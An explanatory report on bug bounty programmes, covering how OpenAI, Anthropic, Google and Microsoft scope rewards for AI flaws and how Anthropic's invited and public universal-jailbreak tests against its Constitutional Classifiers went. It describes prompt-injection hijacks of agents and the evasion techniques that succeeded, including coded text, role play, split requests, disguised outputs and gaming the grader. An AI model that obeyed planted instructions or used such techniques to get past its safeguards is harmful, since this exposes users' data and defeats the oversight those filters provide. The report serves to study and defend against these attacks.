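# Bug bounty programmes for AI companies, from invited testers to public reporting

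## What a bug bounty is and where AI bounties came from

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for valid reports of flaws in a company's products, under rules that the company publishes or writes into a contract. Software companies have made such offers since the 1990s, and AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, now make them too. Some AI bounties accept reports from anyone, and others only from testers the company has picked. Nearly all of their procedure and much of their vocabulary come from ordinary software security.

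### The life of one report

A June 2021 update to Twitter's code introduced a bug that let anyone submit an email address or phone number and learn which account it belonged to (Twitter, 2022).

At the start of January 2022, a researcher who goes by "zhirinovskiy" noticed this and reported it on HackerOne, a website companies use to receive such reports. The report explained how to exploit the flaw. The lookup worked even on people who had switched off being found by phone or email, and an attacker with basic programming skills could run through long lists of numbers to build a database. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, Twitter acknowledged the report on 6 January, and by 13 January had fixed the flaw and paid a bounty of $5,040. The researcher confirmed the fix the same day.

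The researcher in this story was an outsider who earned money only because the report was good. Twitter owned the product, set the rules and decided what the report was worth. HackerOne was the platform that acted as a broker between them. Bugcrowd is another large platform. For *The platformization of cybersecurity*, Plantin and Hurel (2025) interviewed 13 people who manage bounties on the company side about what the platforms do for them. Platforms advise on the scope of a programme (the products and kinds of flaw for which it accepts reports or pays), connect researchers with it, run background checks and handle payments across currencies and tax systems.

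A platform will also triage reports for an extra fee, checking whether each one is real, new, in scope and serious. Managers told Plantin and Hurel that they had no trouble getting reports but struggled to get relevant ones. Much of what arrives is "noise": duplicates, out-of-scope complaints and the raw output of automated scanners. Triagers assign a severity level to each report that passes these checks, often using a numerical scale called the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, and the severity usually determines the payment.

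The company then has to fix the product, which can be slow. The bounty manager is rarely responsible for the faulty code and must find the team that is. One manager told a colleague about an unprotected internal document, and the colleague replied that it did not matter because people did not have the link. Another fought the company's own developers to get even a 90-day deadline for fixes.

The last step is publication. Researchers work in a market that depends on reputation, so they want to describe what they found, but the company wants its customers to install the fix first. The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher and the company agree on a publication date, normally after the fix, and keep the flaw secret until then. Managers described this as a negotiation that sometimes starts with a researcher announcing that they will publish in 90 days regardless.

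In July 2022 Fortune (2022) reported that someone was selling data on more than 5.4 million Twitter users. Twitter had seen no sign of abuse when it repaired the flaw, according to the company notice quoted in Schneier on Security's *Twitter Exposes Personal Information for 5.4 Million Accounts*. The bounty led to a repair in under two weeks, but the flaw had been open for at least six months before anybody reported it, so the repair presumably came too late for those users.

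### Who may report, and who may read the report

A company can accept reports of flaws without paying for them by running a vulnerability disclosure programme (VDP), which sets the rules for reporting and usually offers only thanks. *Binding Operational Directive 20-01* (2020), issued by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), required federal civilian agencies to set one up. Each agency had to list the systems in scope and the tests it allowed, let the general public take part, and promise not to pursue legal action over good-faith research, a protection known as safe harbour. An agency could ask reporters to give it a reasonable, limited time to respond before they told others what they had found, but it could not otherwise restrict disclosure.

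CISA left bounties optional, reasoning that money attracts people who would not otherwise look for flaws but may also attract more poor-quality reports. Companies often run a vulnerability disclosure programme (VDP) and a bounty side by side with different scopes. Matthews's HackerOne guide, *Understanding Public and Private Bug Bounties and Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*, gives the example of a firm whose VDP covers all its web domains while its bounty pays only for flaws in certain applications.

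Bounty programmes also differ in who can take part. A private programme is open only to researchers whom the company has invited or accepted, while a public one takes reports from anyone who meets its rules. Every programme on HackerOne begins private. HackerOne's *Private vs. Public Programs* recommends that a client invite more than 100 researchers and receive at least ten reports before going public, because the volume of reports can then increase five- to tenfold. Some companies keep their programmes private permanently, for instance because the product is sensitive or unreleased, or because testing it takes a rare skill.

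Participants in private programmes generally may not discuss the flaws they report, or even reveal that the programme exists. *If your bug bounty program is private, why do you have it?* (2018), an essay by a researcher who had reported flaws through both big platforms, complains about this secrecy. It argues that private programmes are good for the platforms' revenue and otherwise harmful.

In this field, "public" can mean that anyone may report flaws or that anyone may read the results. A company can accept reports from anyone and still keep them all confidential. But Plantin and Hurel note that people who report through public programmes have more freedom to publish than participants in private ones, who have most likely signed a non-disclosure agreement.

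### What can be wrong with an AI system

A security vulnerability, such as Twitter's lookup flaw, is a weakness in code, configuration or access control that lets someone do something they aren't permitted to do. An AI company's website or payment system can have the same sort of weakness, which isn't specific to AI.

Other flaws arise from the way a model responds to language. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give answers its developer's policy forbids. For example, the maker of a homework assistant might not want it to give away the endings of novels. The assistant refuses when a pupil asks for an ending, but gives it in full when the pupil asks for it as a bedtime story. A universal jailbreak is one technique that works across a wide range of forbidden requests. The bedtime story request would be one if it also got the assistant to hand over quiz answers, write whole essays and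 do most of the other things its maker ruled out.

In a prompt injection, a third party attacks the person using an AI system by planting instructions in text the system will read, which the system then follows. In a harmless case, a gardening website might contain a hidden instruction for AI assistants to recommend one brand of tulip bulb. A user who asks an assistant to summarise the page would get an advertisement in the summary and may not notice it.

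These categories do not cover everything that people might want to report. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common reporting system, uses "flaw" as the broadest term. A flaw is any set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on the safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. It need not involve an attacker or have hurt anyone yet. An incident is an event that has already led to harm, loss or a breach of policy. A hazard is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. Longpre and colleagues define "vulnerability" in the same words as "hazard", and say that safety engineers tend to use "hazard" while security specialists tend to use "vulnerability".

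Twitter's lookup would have been a vulnerability from June 2021, and an incident once somebody used it to harvest accounts.

### Software bounties before AI

In October 1995 Netscape, which made an early web browser, announced a "Bugs Bounty" for the test versions of Navigator 2.0. The first user to report a bug would win a prize based on the bug's importance, according to *netscape rewards bug finders* (1995), a news item reposted to a mailing list that month. Decipher's *Lawyers, Bugs, and Money*, a history of bug bounties, dates their real take-off to 2004, when Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, offered $500 for reports of critical security bugs. Mozilla made its first payments on 14 September that year, according to its *Milestone* (2013).

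According to Plantin and Hurel, Google and Meta drew wide attention with their bug bounty programmes in the early 2010s, Microsoft and others followed, and the large bug bounty platforms appeared in the same decade. They credit the US Department of Defense's 2016 event, Hack the Pentagon, with making bug bounties respectable.

### Proposals to pay for bias and safety flaws

The idea of extending bounties to AI predates most of the AI products people now use. Kucenko, Dennler and He (2025), in *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties*, trace bounties for AI bias to two articles from 2018. In April 2020, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a long report on how outsiders could check AI developers' claims, made a fuller case for AI bounties.

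The report argued that people outside a company had too little incentive to look for bias or safety problems in its systems, and no formal way to report them. Journalists and civil society groups had therefore done much of the work of exposing biased systems, while users complained on social media. The report recommended that developers pilot "bias and safety bounties", since more users might go to the developer first if they could report problems there and get paid for it. The safety bounties would cover testing claims about a model's behaviour, such as the claim that it stays reliable when conditions differ from those in its training.

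*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* describes how AI bounties differ from software bounties. Security researchers had developed norms, though no consensus, on how long to give a company before disclosing a flaw publicly, but nothing comparable existed for AI. Flaws in AI models also don't always have a ready fix. The paper suggests that a company might sometimes pay for these findings anyway, because it is useful for users to know about a limitation nobody can yet remove. It leaves open how much to pay for a problem and how to judge a submission. It also warns that a company may advertise a bounty publicly but keep the submissions private, which provides little assurance unless the company has explicit rules for handling them promptly and fairly.

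*Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) repeated the case a year later, by which time there was an experiment to cite. It added that the academics and journalists who find harms usually have limited access to the systems they study, and that developers often treat them as adversaries.

### Twitter's image-cropping contest

Twitter cropped photo previews around the point that a model predicted would draw a viewer's eye. In 2020 many users complained that the model favoured white faces over black ones. Twitter tested it and confirmed that it did not treat everyone equally. The company published the code and in May 2021 began showing ordinary photos uncropped on its mobile timeline.

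Twitter then held a contest asking outsiders to find what it had missed. The contest ran from 30 July to 6 August 2021 and was open to anyone with a HackerOne account. The winners were announced at DEF CON, a yearly hacker conference. Twitter (2021) called it the industry's first algorithmic bias bounty. The company kept the contest separate from its existing security bounty and would close any bias report sent to the security programme as "Not Applicable".

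Four judges scored the entries. Harms that arose from natural images earned more points than harms that required a doctored one, and the score rose with severity, the number of people affected and the quality of the evidence, among other things. Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* describes what the prizewinners found:

| Prize | Finding |
|---|---|
| First, $3,500 | The model preferred faces that were slimmer, younger, more feminine and lighter-skinned |
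| Second, $1,000 | It rarely picked out people with white hair in group pictures; the entry also studied photos of groups with people with disabilities |
| Third, $500 | It favoured English over Arabic script in memes |
| Most innovative, $1,000 | It preferred emojis with lighter skin |
| Most generalisable, $1,000 | Adding simple padding around an image could defeat the cropping |

AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* explains that the winner built a tool that altered faces step by step to make the model less likely to crop them out, then looked at how the faces had changed. Several other entries dealt with groups that Twitter's analysis had not considered, such as veterans and religious minorities. This is decent evidence that outsiders see things a company's staff do not, at least when they get the code.

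The contest also carried little risk for Twitter. The Algorithmic Justice League, a US non-profit that studies harms from AI, examined it in a report on bounties for algorithmic harm, and Kucenko and colleagues summarise the group's objections. The model's faults were already notorious, Twitter had partly retired it, and the code contained no secrets. The people who first raised concerns got neither credit nor money. The scoring also awarded extra points for the number of people affected, which gave entrants a reason to ignore harms to small groups, such as trans people.

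The prizes were also modest, totalling $7,000. Five months later, Twitter paid zhirinovskiy nearly three quarters of that amount for reporting a single security flaw, which was more than the contest's winner had received.

Twitter did not run another public bias bounty. When Kucenko and colleagues searched in November 2024, they found only four others, run by two non-profits, the US Department of Defense and Bugcrowd. All five were contests with a deadline rather than standing offers like those software companies make. OpenAI's bounty is a standing offer, and on its security page OpenAI asks for "vulnerabilities, bugs, or security flaws".

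## Which flaws in an AI system qualify for a reward

AI companies mostly reward flaws that let an attacker harm someone else, for example by reading a stranger's messages or taking over an account. Someone who gets a chatbot to write forbidden text in their own chat window usually earns nothing from a public programme. Companies disagree about many cases between these two.

### The rules of five programmes

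Anthropic limits its security bounty to weaknesses in its infrastructure and code, under the policy it posted on 7 May 2026.

OpenAI has two bounties. Its Security bounty opened in April 2023 and had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities by March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) lists ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and the API Platform among the core products. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* includes one of OpenAI's examples of a well-paid flaw, which lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with a single click. The newer Safety bounty covers risks that do not count as security vulnerabilities.

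Google launched a separate bounty programme for AI flaws in October 2025. Google executives Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) explained in *How we're securing the AI frontier* that it would bring security and abuse problems under one set of rules. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists the attacks that qualify. Microsoft's main AI bounty, the *Copilot Bounty Program*, covers its consumer assistant, Copilot, on the web, in the Edge browser, in Windows, in phone apps, and on WhatsApp and Telegram.

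| Programme | Pays for | Normally does not pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, security | Weaknesses in infrastructure and code | Jailbreaks, harmful content, hallucinations, account takeovers, denial of service |
| OpenAI, Security | Access to accounts, data or features beyond a user's permissions | Safety and abuse risks that are not security vulnerabilities (these go to the Safety bounty) |
| OpenAI, Safety | Hijacked agents, leaks of proprietary information, evasion of account controls | Jailbreaks, suggestions for general product improvements |
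| Google, AI products, per SecurityWeek | Changes to a victim's account or data, leaks of sensitive data, theft of model parameters, persistent denial of service | Jailbreaks and other problems with content |
| Microsoft, Copilot | Flaws of at least Moderate severity that affect customers' security | Prompt injections that affect only the attacker, leaks of the system prompt, problems with content, denial of service |

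A flaw that qualifies for a reward at one company can be excluded at another. OpenAI advertises a large reward for a one-click account takeover, while Anthropic lists account takeovers as exclusions. Anthropic may mainly want to stop people from testing on strangers' accounts, since the same entry mentions brute-force attacks on accounts that are not the researcher's own. It can still choose to pay for an excluded finding, but a researcher who read only the list would probably take an account takeover elsewhere.

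Companies also differ over the theft of a model. Microsoft rates the theft of a confidential model as Critical, and gives the example of an attacker who builds a working equivalent by studying the model's answers. The rules that Google (2023) published when it first offered money for AI bugs required an attacker to extract the exact architecture or weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Both companies consider how sensitive the training data is. Google would pay someone who reconstructed private records from it, but not someone who recovered public text.

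Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that researchers often could not tell what was in scope, even after careful reading. They note that Google, for example, defines four kinds of prompt attack and accepts reports of three, which matches Google's 2023 table. Google rejected jailbreaks but accepted prompt injections that changed a victim's account without the victim noticing, and injections into tools whose output is used to make decisions about the victim. It accepted extraction of the system prompt, the hidden instructions a company gives a model before the conversation starts, only if the prompt contained sensitive information.

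Since October 2025 Google has sorted AI flaws into eight categories, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. Google admitted at the time that its scope "wasn't always clear". Google calls a flaw AI-related if interaction with a generative model is an integral part of it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

Press reports disagree about whether Google pays for prompt injection. SecurityWeek lists it among the exclusions, along with jailbreaks. But OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* describes one of Google's examples of a qualifying bug, a planted prompt that makes a Google Home device unlock a door. Google probably judges an injection by its result, treating it as a content problem if it only changes what a chatbot writes and as an attack if it unlocks the user's front door.

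### OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty

OpenAI's Security bounty did not cover some flaws that can cause harm. For example, a web page can trick an AI agent (an AI system that takes actions for its user, such as browsing or sending mail) into forwarding someone's private files. This can happen without any fault in the code or access controls, because the agent already has permission to read and send the files. On 25 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a public Safety Bug Bounty for flaws that pose a real risk of abuse or harm even if they are not security vulnerabilities.

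Most of the announcement deals with agents. OpenAI will pay for reports of text planted by an attacker that hijacks a victim's agent and gets it to do something harmful or leak the user's sensitive information. The hijack must be reproducible at least 50% of the time. The products covered include ChatGPT Agent, the Atlas browser, Codex and the connectors that link ChatGPT to other services, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

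OpenAI will also pay if one of its agents carries out a forbidden action on OpenAI's own website at scale. OpenAI gives no example, but an agent that opened thousands of accounts on request would presumably count. Other harmful actions by agents can qualify if the report shows plausible and material harm. Some agents reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to software and data. Researchers may test these connections only in ways the tools' terms of service allow.

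OpenAI also pays for reports of model answers that reveal proprietary information related to reasoning, and of other flaws that expose its secrets. It refuses to pay for jailbreaks, even though they too involve what a model writes to the person who asked. The two cases differ because a leak of proprietary information harms OpenAI itself.

The Safety bounty's remaining category is account and platform integrity. It includes bypassing the controls that keep out automated users, manipulating the signals OpenAI uses to decide whether to trust an account, and evading a restriction, suspension or ban. A flaw that gives someone features or data beyond their permissions, such as one that lets a free user into paid features, belongs in the Security bounty. Staff from both bounties triage the reports and can move them across, so submitting to the wrong one should not disadvantage the researcher much.

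The programme's rules, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*, also require a fault in the design or implementation of an active product that an attacker could abuse to cause material harm. Researchers must use their own test accounts as the victims. There must also be clear steps that would address the problem, because OpenAI says it is paying for bug fixes and cannot reward requests for general improvements. A complaint that an agent is too trusting would fail that last condition, but a report that a particular agent sends mail without asking, and should ask, has a much better chance.

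### What a 50% success rate means

Ordinary software bugs usually recur every time under the same conditions, but language models are probabilistic, so the same planted instruction may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. According to Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, when an attack fails to reproduce, triage staff cannot tell whether they are doing something wrong, the report is mistaken, or the behaviour happens about once in a hundred attempts.

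A 50% threshold makes that problem manageable. If a hijack works half the time, five attempts will all fail only about 3% of the time (one in 32). If it works once in a hundred attempts, a triager would need about 300 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

The threshold is less exact than it looks. Suppose a researcher runs a hijack 20 times and it succeeds 11 times. That is 55%, which is over the line. But 20 trials is a small sample, and the underlying success rate could be quite different. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for this situation, gives the range of rates reasonably compatible with the result:

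(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (0.55), n is the number of trials (20) and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is 0.54 plus or minus 0.20, or about 34% to 74%, so the hijack may well work less than half the time.

Chance can therefore decide cases near the 50% threshold. A hijack with a true success rate of 40% will succeed in at least 10 of 20 trials about a quarter of the time, and one with a true rate of 60% will fall short about one time in eight. A researcher who wanted the whole confidence interval above 50% would need 15 successes out of 20, or nearly 400 trials if the observed rate stayed at 55%. OpenAI did not specify in its announcement how many trials it expects or who must run them. This matters little for a hijack that works nine times in ten, but a researcher with a borderline one would be wise to run many more than 20 trials.

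The model may also change between the researcher's test and OpenAI's. Google found that closely related models can respond differently to the same input, and that a problem can disappear and return as the company adjusts a model's training.

A bigger worry is that the threshold measures how easily staff can confirm a flaw rather than how dangerous it is. An attacker who plants an instruction in 10,000 emails doesn't need it to work half the time. If each email reached an agent, a 1% success rate would still mean 100 victims. OpenAI can consider flaws outside its listed categories case by case, so it could reward such a finding, but it doesn't promise to.

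### Rude answers, leaked mail and automatic edits

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not pay for a jailbreak that gets a chatbot to swear at the person using it, and Microsoft normally does not either. OpenAI gives almost exactly this example of something it will not reward, along with answers that anyone could easily find through a search engine. Anthropic has an email address for jailbreak reports, and Google asks people to use the feedback buttons in its products. Microsoft includes offensive language among the content issues it may investigate, but it gives those issues no severity rating.

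That seems right for swearing, which the user asked for and nobody else saw. It is harder to accept if the forbidden answer is dangerous. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its Safety bounty but offers to consider flaws that create a direct path to user harm and have discrete fixes, so a researcher with a serious jailbreak would have to guess which rule applies. Microsoft tells people to report vulnerabilities in OpenAI's models directly to OpenAI. If a jailbreak works on Copilot because of a weakness in an OpenAI model, Microsoft can refer the researcher to a company whose public bounties also exclude jailbreaks.

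Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a document that contains a planted instruction to send the user's mail to a stranger, and the agent obeys. Google lists an attack of this type among its examples of qualifying bugs. OpenAI would pay if the attack met the 50% threshold and the researcher had tried it only on their own test accounts. Microsoft would rate it Critical if it needed no action from the user and Important if it needed a click or more, and both ratings qualify for a reward. The victim must be someone other than the attacker, so a researcher should show that an attacker using one test account can make the agent send mail from another.

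Prompt injection is less certain to qualify at Anthropic, whose policy does not mention it. The policy excludes "issues related to model content and responses", and a triager could argue that this covers an agent obeying a planted instruction. But Anthropic accepts reports of ways to bypass the permission prompt in Claude Code, its coding agent, which asks the user before running commands. An injection that got a command past that prompt would presumably qualify as such a bypass, whatever the model had written. Even then the researcher might not be paid, because Anthropic is working on a broad fix for these bypasses and warns that it will probably close as duplicates any reports the fix would cover.

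In the last case, the user has chosen to switch off a safeguard. Claude Code has a mode in which it edits files without asking for approval each time. In that mode it can change any file in the folder where it is working, and other software on the computer may then run some of those files. An edit can therefore cause code to run, although the user agreed only to automatic edits. Under Anthropic's policy, this is the responsibility of the user who switched the mode on and does not count as a vulnerability.

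A reasonable case for that rule is that the agent is doing what the user told it to do, and a company cannot pay a bounty every time a convenient setting turns out to be risky. Microsoft takes a similar view of Copilot flaws that depend on how users configure the product. In a bounty for participants in a hacking event in February and March 2026, it also excluded flaws in agents that users had designed insecurely.

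But a user who agrees to automatic edits may not realise that other programs will run the edited files, and has certainly not agreed to let a stranger choose the edits. If a planted instruction in a downloaded project caused the harmful edit, the finding would resemble the leaked mail much more than a careless setting, yet Anthropic's wording makes no exception for it. Anthropic can, at its discretion, pay $100 for a report that leads it to describe a security risk in its documentation, so reporting the danger might earn something even if the behaviour stays the same. At its 2026 event, Microsoft did not pay for flaws that it addressed only by updating documentation.

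### Should a public bounty pay for jailbreaks?

The companies argue that jailbreaks should be left out because they are not discrete bugs, nobody can patch them one at a time, and they have no clear severity. A bounty programme needs discrete, fixable bugs with a clear severity to decide whom to pay, how much, and what to fix. OpenAI's requirement of "actionable, discrete remediation steps" in its Safety bounty reflects the same reasoning. Google explained its reasons more fully after a year of paying for AI bugs.

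Google pays the first person to report a bug, so its staff must be able to tell whether two reports describe the same one, which they found hard with jailbreaks. If a second pupil got the novel's ending out of the homework assistant by asking for a puppet show instead of a bedtime story, that might be a new jailbreak or a version of the old one. Planted instructions also come in endless wordings, though, and OpenAI, Google and Microsoft still pay for at least some of those. Companies merge related reports in ordinary security work too. Anthropic pays one bounty for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause, and a company could similarly pay once for each jailbreak technique, though somebody would still have to decide where one technique ends and the next begins. Google evidently did not think this problem was hopeless, since it planned to give grants to selected researchers partly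 to work out how to solve it.

The more serious difficulty is that patching one jailbreak may leave others open. Twitter could fix the flaw in its account lookup, but a developer who trains the homework assistant to refuse requests framed as bedtime stories may still have to deal with the same requests framed as a puppet show. Google suspects that any model may have infinitely many jailbreaks and that preventing them all may be infeasible. It also thinks content problems need long-term work across several disciplines, which a one-off reward does not suit, according to Génération-NT's *IA : un bug bounty de Google avec jusqu'à 30 000 $*.

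Google has paid for reports of problems that have no simple fix. Its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* cover product features that people can misuse to cause unexpected damage. Google often leaves such a feature running and adds protections against large-scale misuse.

The companies' best reason for paying for reports of hijacked agents but not jailbreaks is probably that they can limit what a hijacked agent does, for instance by making it ask before it sends mail, even if they can't stop the model from following a planted instruction. With a jailbreak, the harm is in the answer itself, so the developer has to change the model or filter its inputs and outputs. Jailbreak reports are still useful, because to improve the model or the filter, a developer needs examples of what gets through.

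The severity of a jailbreak's harm to users is hard to assess because a jailbreak usually affects only the session of the person who wrote it. Microsoft can rate a theft of mail by whose data the attacker got and how many clicks it took, but it has no comparable scale for content. A dangerous answer can also harm people outside the conversation, such as the victims of a weapon that a chatbot helped someone make. Google concedes that jailbreaks do real harm.

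Companies also already rank content roughly. When Microsoft decides whether to investigate a content issue, it considers the depth of the answer, how available the information is elsewhere and how the user interacted with the model. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material, it asks whether the answer contains information that is not readily available to the public. OpenAI dismisses reports of rude language but pays for reports of biological risks through a private programme. These judgements could be the start of a severity scale, though applying one to weapons would require experts whom a bounty team may not have.

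Some content would be unsuitable for any ordinary bounty. Microsoft's security team does not accept reports involving child sexual abuse material and directs people to other channels. The child safety experts whom Longpre and colleagues consulted warned that people could inadvertently distribute illegal material through reporting forms.

Kotsovinos and Flynn's more practical reason for keeping content reports out of Google's bounty is that the feedback buttons record details, such as the user's context and the model version, that Google's staff need to diagnose what went wrong. But a bounty can collect these details too. Microsoft asks researchers who report Copilot flaws to include a conversation ID, and Google could presumably ask for something similar.

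Together, the objections do not make a good case for an open offer to pay for every jailbreak, because the company would have to sort through a great many variations, many of them harmless. They make a better case for a narrow bounty, where the company decides in advance which forbidden answers matter and what counts as getting them. OpenAI runs private bounties of this kind for biological risks. These have covered ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and researchers have to apply to take part.

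## Invite-only tests for universal jailbreaks

OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for universal jailbreaks, but only from testers who have applied and been accepted. Each company writes a short list of dangerous questions, mostly about biological weapons, and pays for a technique that gets its model to answer all of them.

### How a test works

Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), researchers apply through a form, and Anthropic invites those it accepts through HackerOne. After they sign a non-disclosure agreement, Anthropic gives them a set of harmful questions about biology and free access to a version of its most advanced model with the same safeguards as the public one. They may use this access only for authorised testing, and can submit jailbreaks whenever they find them.

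The safeguards under test are filters called Constitutional Classifiers, which are AI models separate from the one that answers the user. They check prompts and answers for forbidden content and can stop an answer halfway through. To train them, Anthropic writes a "constitution", a list of the kinds of content it allows and forbids, and has a model produce many examples of each. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the example of a list that allows recipes for mustard but forbids recipes for mustard gas.

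Somebody also has to decide whether an answer is detailed enough to count. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic did this in its first large test. Anthropic put each question to a version of the model without safeguards and turned its answers into a rubric, a checklist of the facts a full answer would contain. Another model then marked the answers the researchers had obtained against the rubric. An answer passed if it scored at least half the unrestricted answers' average.

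Suppose the maker of the homework assistant ran a test like this on the endings of eight novels. For one novel, the rubric has 12 plot points, and an assistant with no restrictions mentions 10 of them on average. A pupil who gets the real assistant to reveal five passes that question. If the same trick lets the pupil pass all eight questions, it is universal.

Anthropic now pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. The amount depends on how many questions the technique works on and how detailed and accurate the answers are. Anthropic alone decides what qualifies.

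### Anthropic's first invited round

In the summer of 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a safeguard it had not yet released. It already had an invite-only bounty for safety problems in its released models. The company planned to start the new initiative with invited researchers and open it more broadly later, according to Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*.

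Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, choosing them for their experience, available time and ethical judgement. They ranged from university professors to motivated newcomers. Only 183 became active, which Sharma and colleagues defined as sending at least 15 prompts and triggering the filters at least three times.

The participants had two months to get the system to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic told them how the system was built. For most of the programme, they could also submit a set of answers, learn which ones had passed, and try once more. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that the participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They calibrated the estimate using participants' self-reported hours, so it may be too high.

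Nobody won, because none of the 113 reports that participants submitted passed all ten questions. Nine reports passed more than six. When Sharma and colleagues applied a stricter standard, under which an answer had to be as detailed as the unrestricted model's, no report passed more than five. The most successful participant passed six by that standard across all their reports.

Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total, or about $20 for each estimated hour of work.

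One report initially looked like a universal jailbreak, but a programming error was letting participants receive up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) after the filter had flagged an answer as harmful. Sharma and colleagues did not count this as a failure of the classifiers. That is reasonable if the aim is to measure the classifiers, but an attacker would still have got the text.

Many of the highest-scoring reports exploited the grading more than they beat the filters. Some participants reworded a harmful question until it was close to an innocent one. Others got the model to write very long answers so that some of the text would match the rubric. The counts of passed questions therefore probably make the filters look weaker than they were.

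This version of the filters was also far too strict to use, because it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. The round showed that a very strict filter could withstand two months of attacks by 183 people, but not how well a usable one would hold up.

### The open challenge of February 2025

By then, Anthropic had built a more practical version of its filters. It raised refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, and in automated tests it cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. On 3 February 2025, Anthropic put a model with these filters online and invited anyone to attack it for a week.

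The challenge had eight levels, each with one question about chemical weapons, and an automated grader told participants whether they had passed. At first there was no prize. On the third day Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do it with a universal jailbreak.

No one cleared the last level in the first five days. Four entrants did so on the sixth and seventh, and Anthropic judged that one of them, a two-person team, had used a universal jailbreak. Another entrant's technique was a borderline case because it needed substantial changes for some questions, and the entrant had to feed in parts of the answer for the last one. Successful attempts commonly used coded text, role play and harmless words in place of forbidden ones. Anthropic paid the two advertised prizes and gave the other two entrants $25,000 between them.

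| | Invited round, 2024 | Open challenge, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active, of 405 invited | 339 |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Length | Two months | One week |
| Questions | Ten, on four kinds of weapon | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | Results after submission, with one retry | Automated grader during the test |
| Passed every question | Nobody | Four entrants, one with a universal jailbreak |
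| Paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |

The figure 339 is also the number of people who passed the first level, so it probably leaves out those who tried but didn't pass any. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports more than 300,000 chat interactions.

The invited researchers and the public attacked different systems, so the results don't show that the public found something the experts had missed. The invited researchers faced filters that refused nearly half of all requests, while the public apparently faced the newer and more lenient version. The public also got much faster feedback. Total hours were similar, so opening the test to everyone did not bring in much more work. A fair comparison would have given both groups the same filters, questions and grader.

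Anthropic pointed out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. A real attacker has no grader and could only check a weapon recipe by trying to follow it. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, but on a live product it could investigate users who kept triggering them and update the filters if it found a weakness.

The grader also made mistakes. It refused to mark about 1% of all submissions and about 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic calculated that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of all submissions. It fixed the errors and re-marked the work of the two people who had got stuck on the last level.

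### Later rounds and their results

Anthropic (2025) returned to invite-only testing in May, offering up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of updated classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Researchers from the 2024 round and new applicants took part. Anthropic said it was keeping the round invite-only so that it could respond to submissions promptly. The round ran until 18 May 2025, although some listings date it to 2026. Four days after it closed, Anthropic moved the participants to a new invite-only bounty on Claude Opus 4.

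*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), published in January 2026, reports how four successive safeguards fared against bounty hunters. The maximum reward ranged from $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the round. Every test had eight questions, and to pass, an answer again had to contain at least half the detail of an unrestricted one. In the paper, a "high-risk vulnerability" is a technique that passes at least six questions. In the table below, a universal jailbreak is a technique that passed all eight.

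| Safeguard | Model | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for prompts and answers | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One filter that reads both together | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Cheap filter, then a stronger one | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production version | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

Invited researchers can also find universal jailbreaks. The four found on the oldest system took an average of 27 hours each, by the finders' own estimates, and the one found on its successor took 100 hours.

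The first two rows also show how a company can use this kind of testing to improve its filters. Cunningham and colleagues identified two classes of attack on the old filters. In one, attackers split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces. In the other, they had the model disguise its answer so that the output filter did not recognise it. Some of these disguised answers made sense only alongside the prompt, but the output filter checked the answer without the prompt. Anthropic therefore replaced the two old filters with a single one that checks the answer and prompt together.

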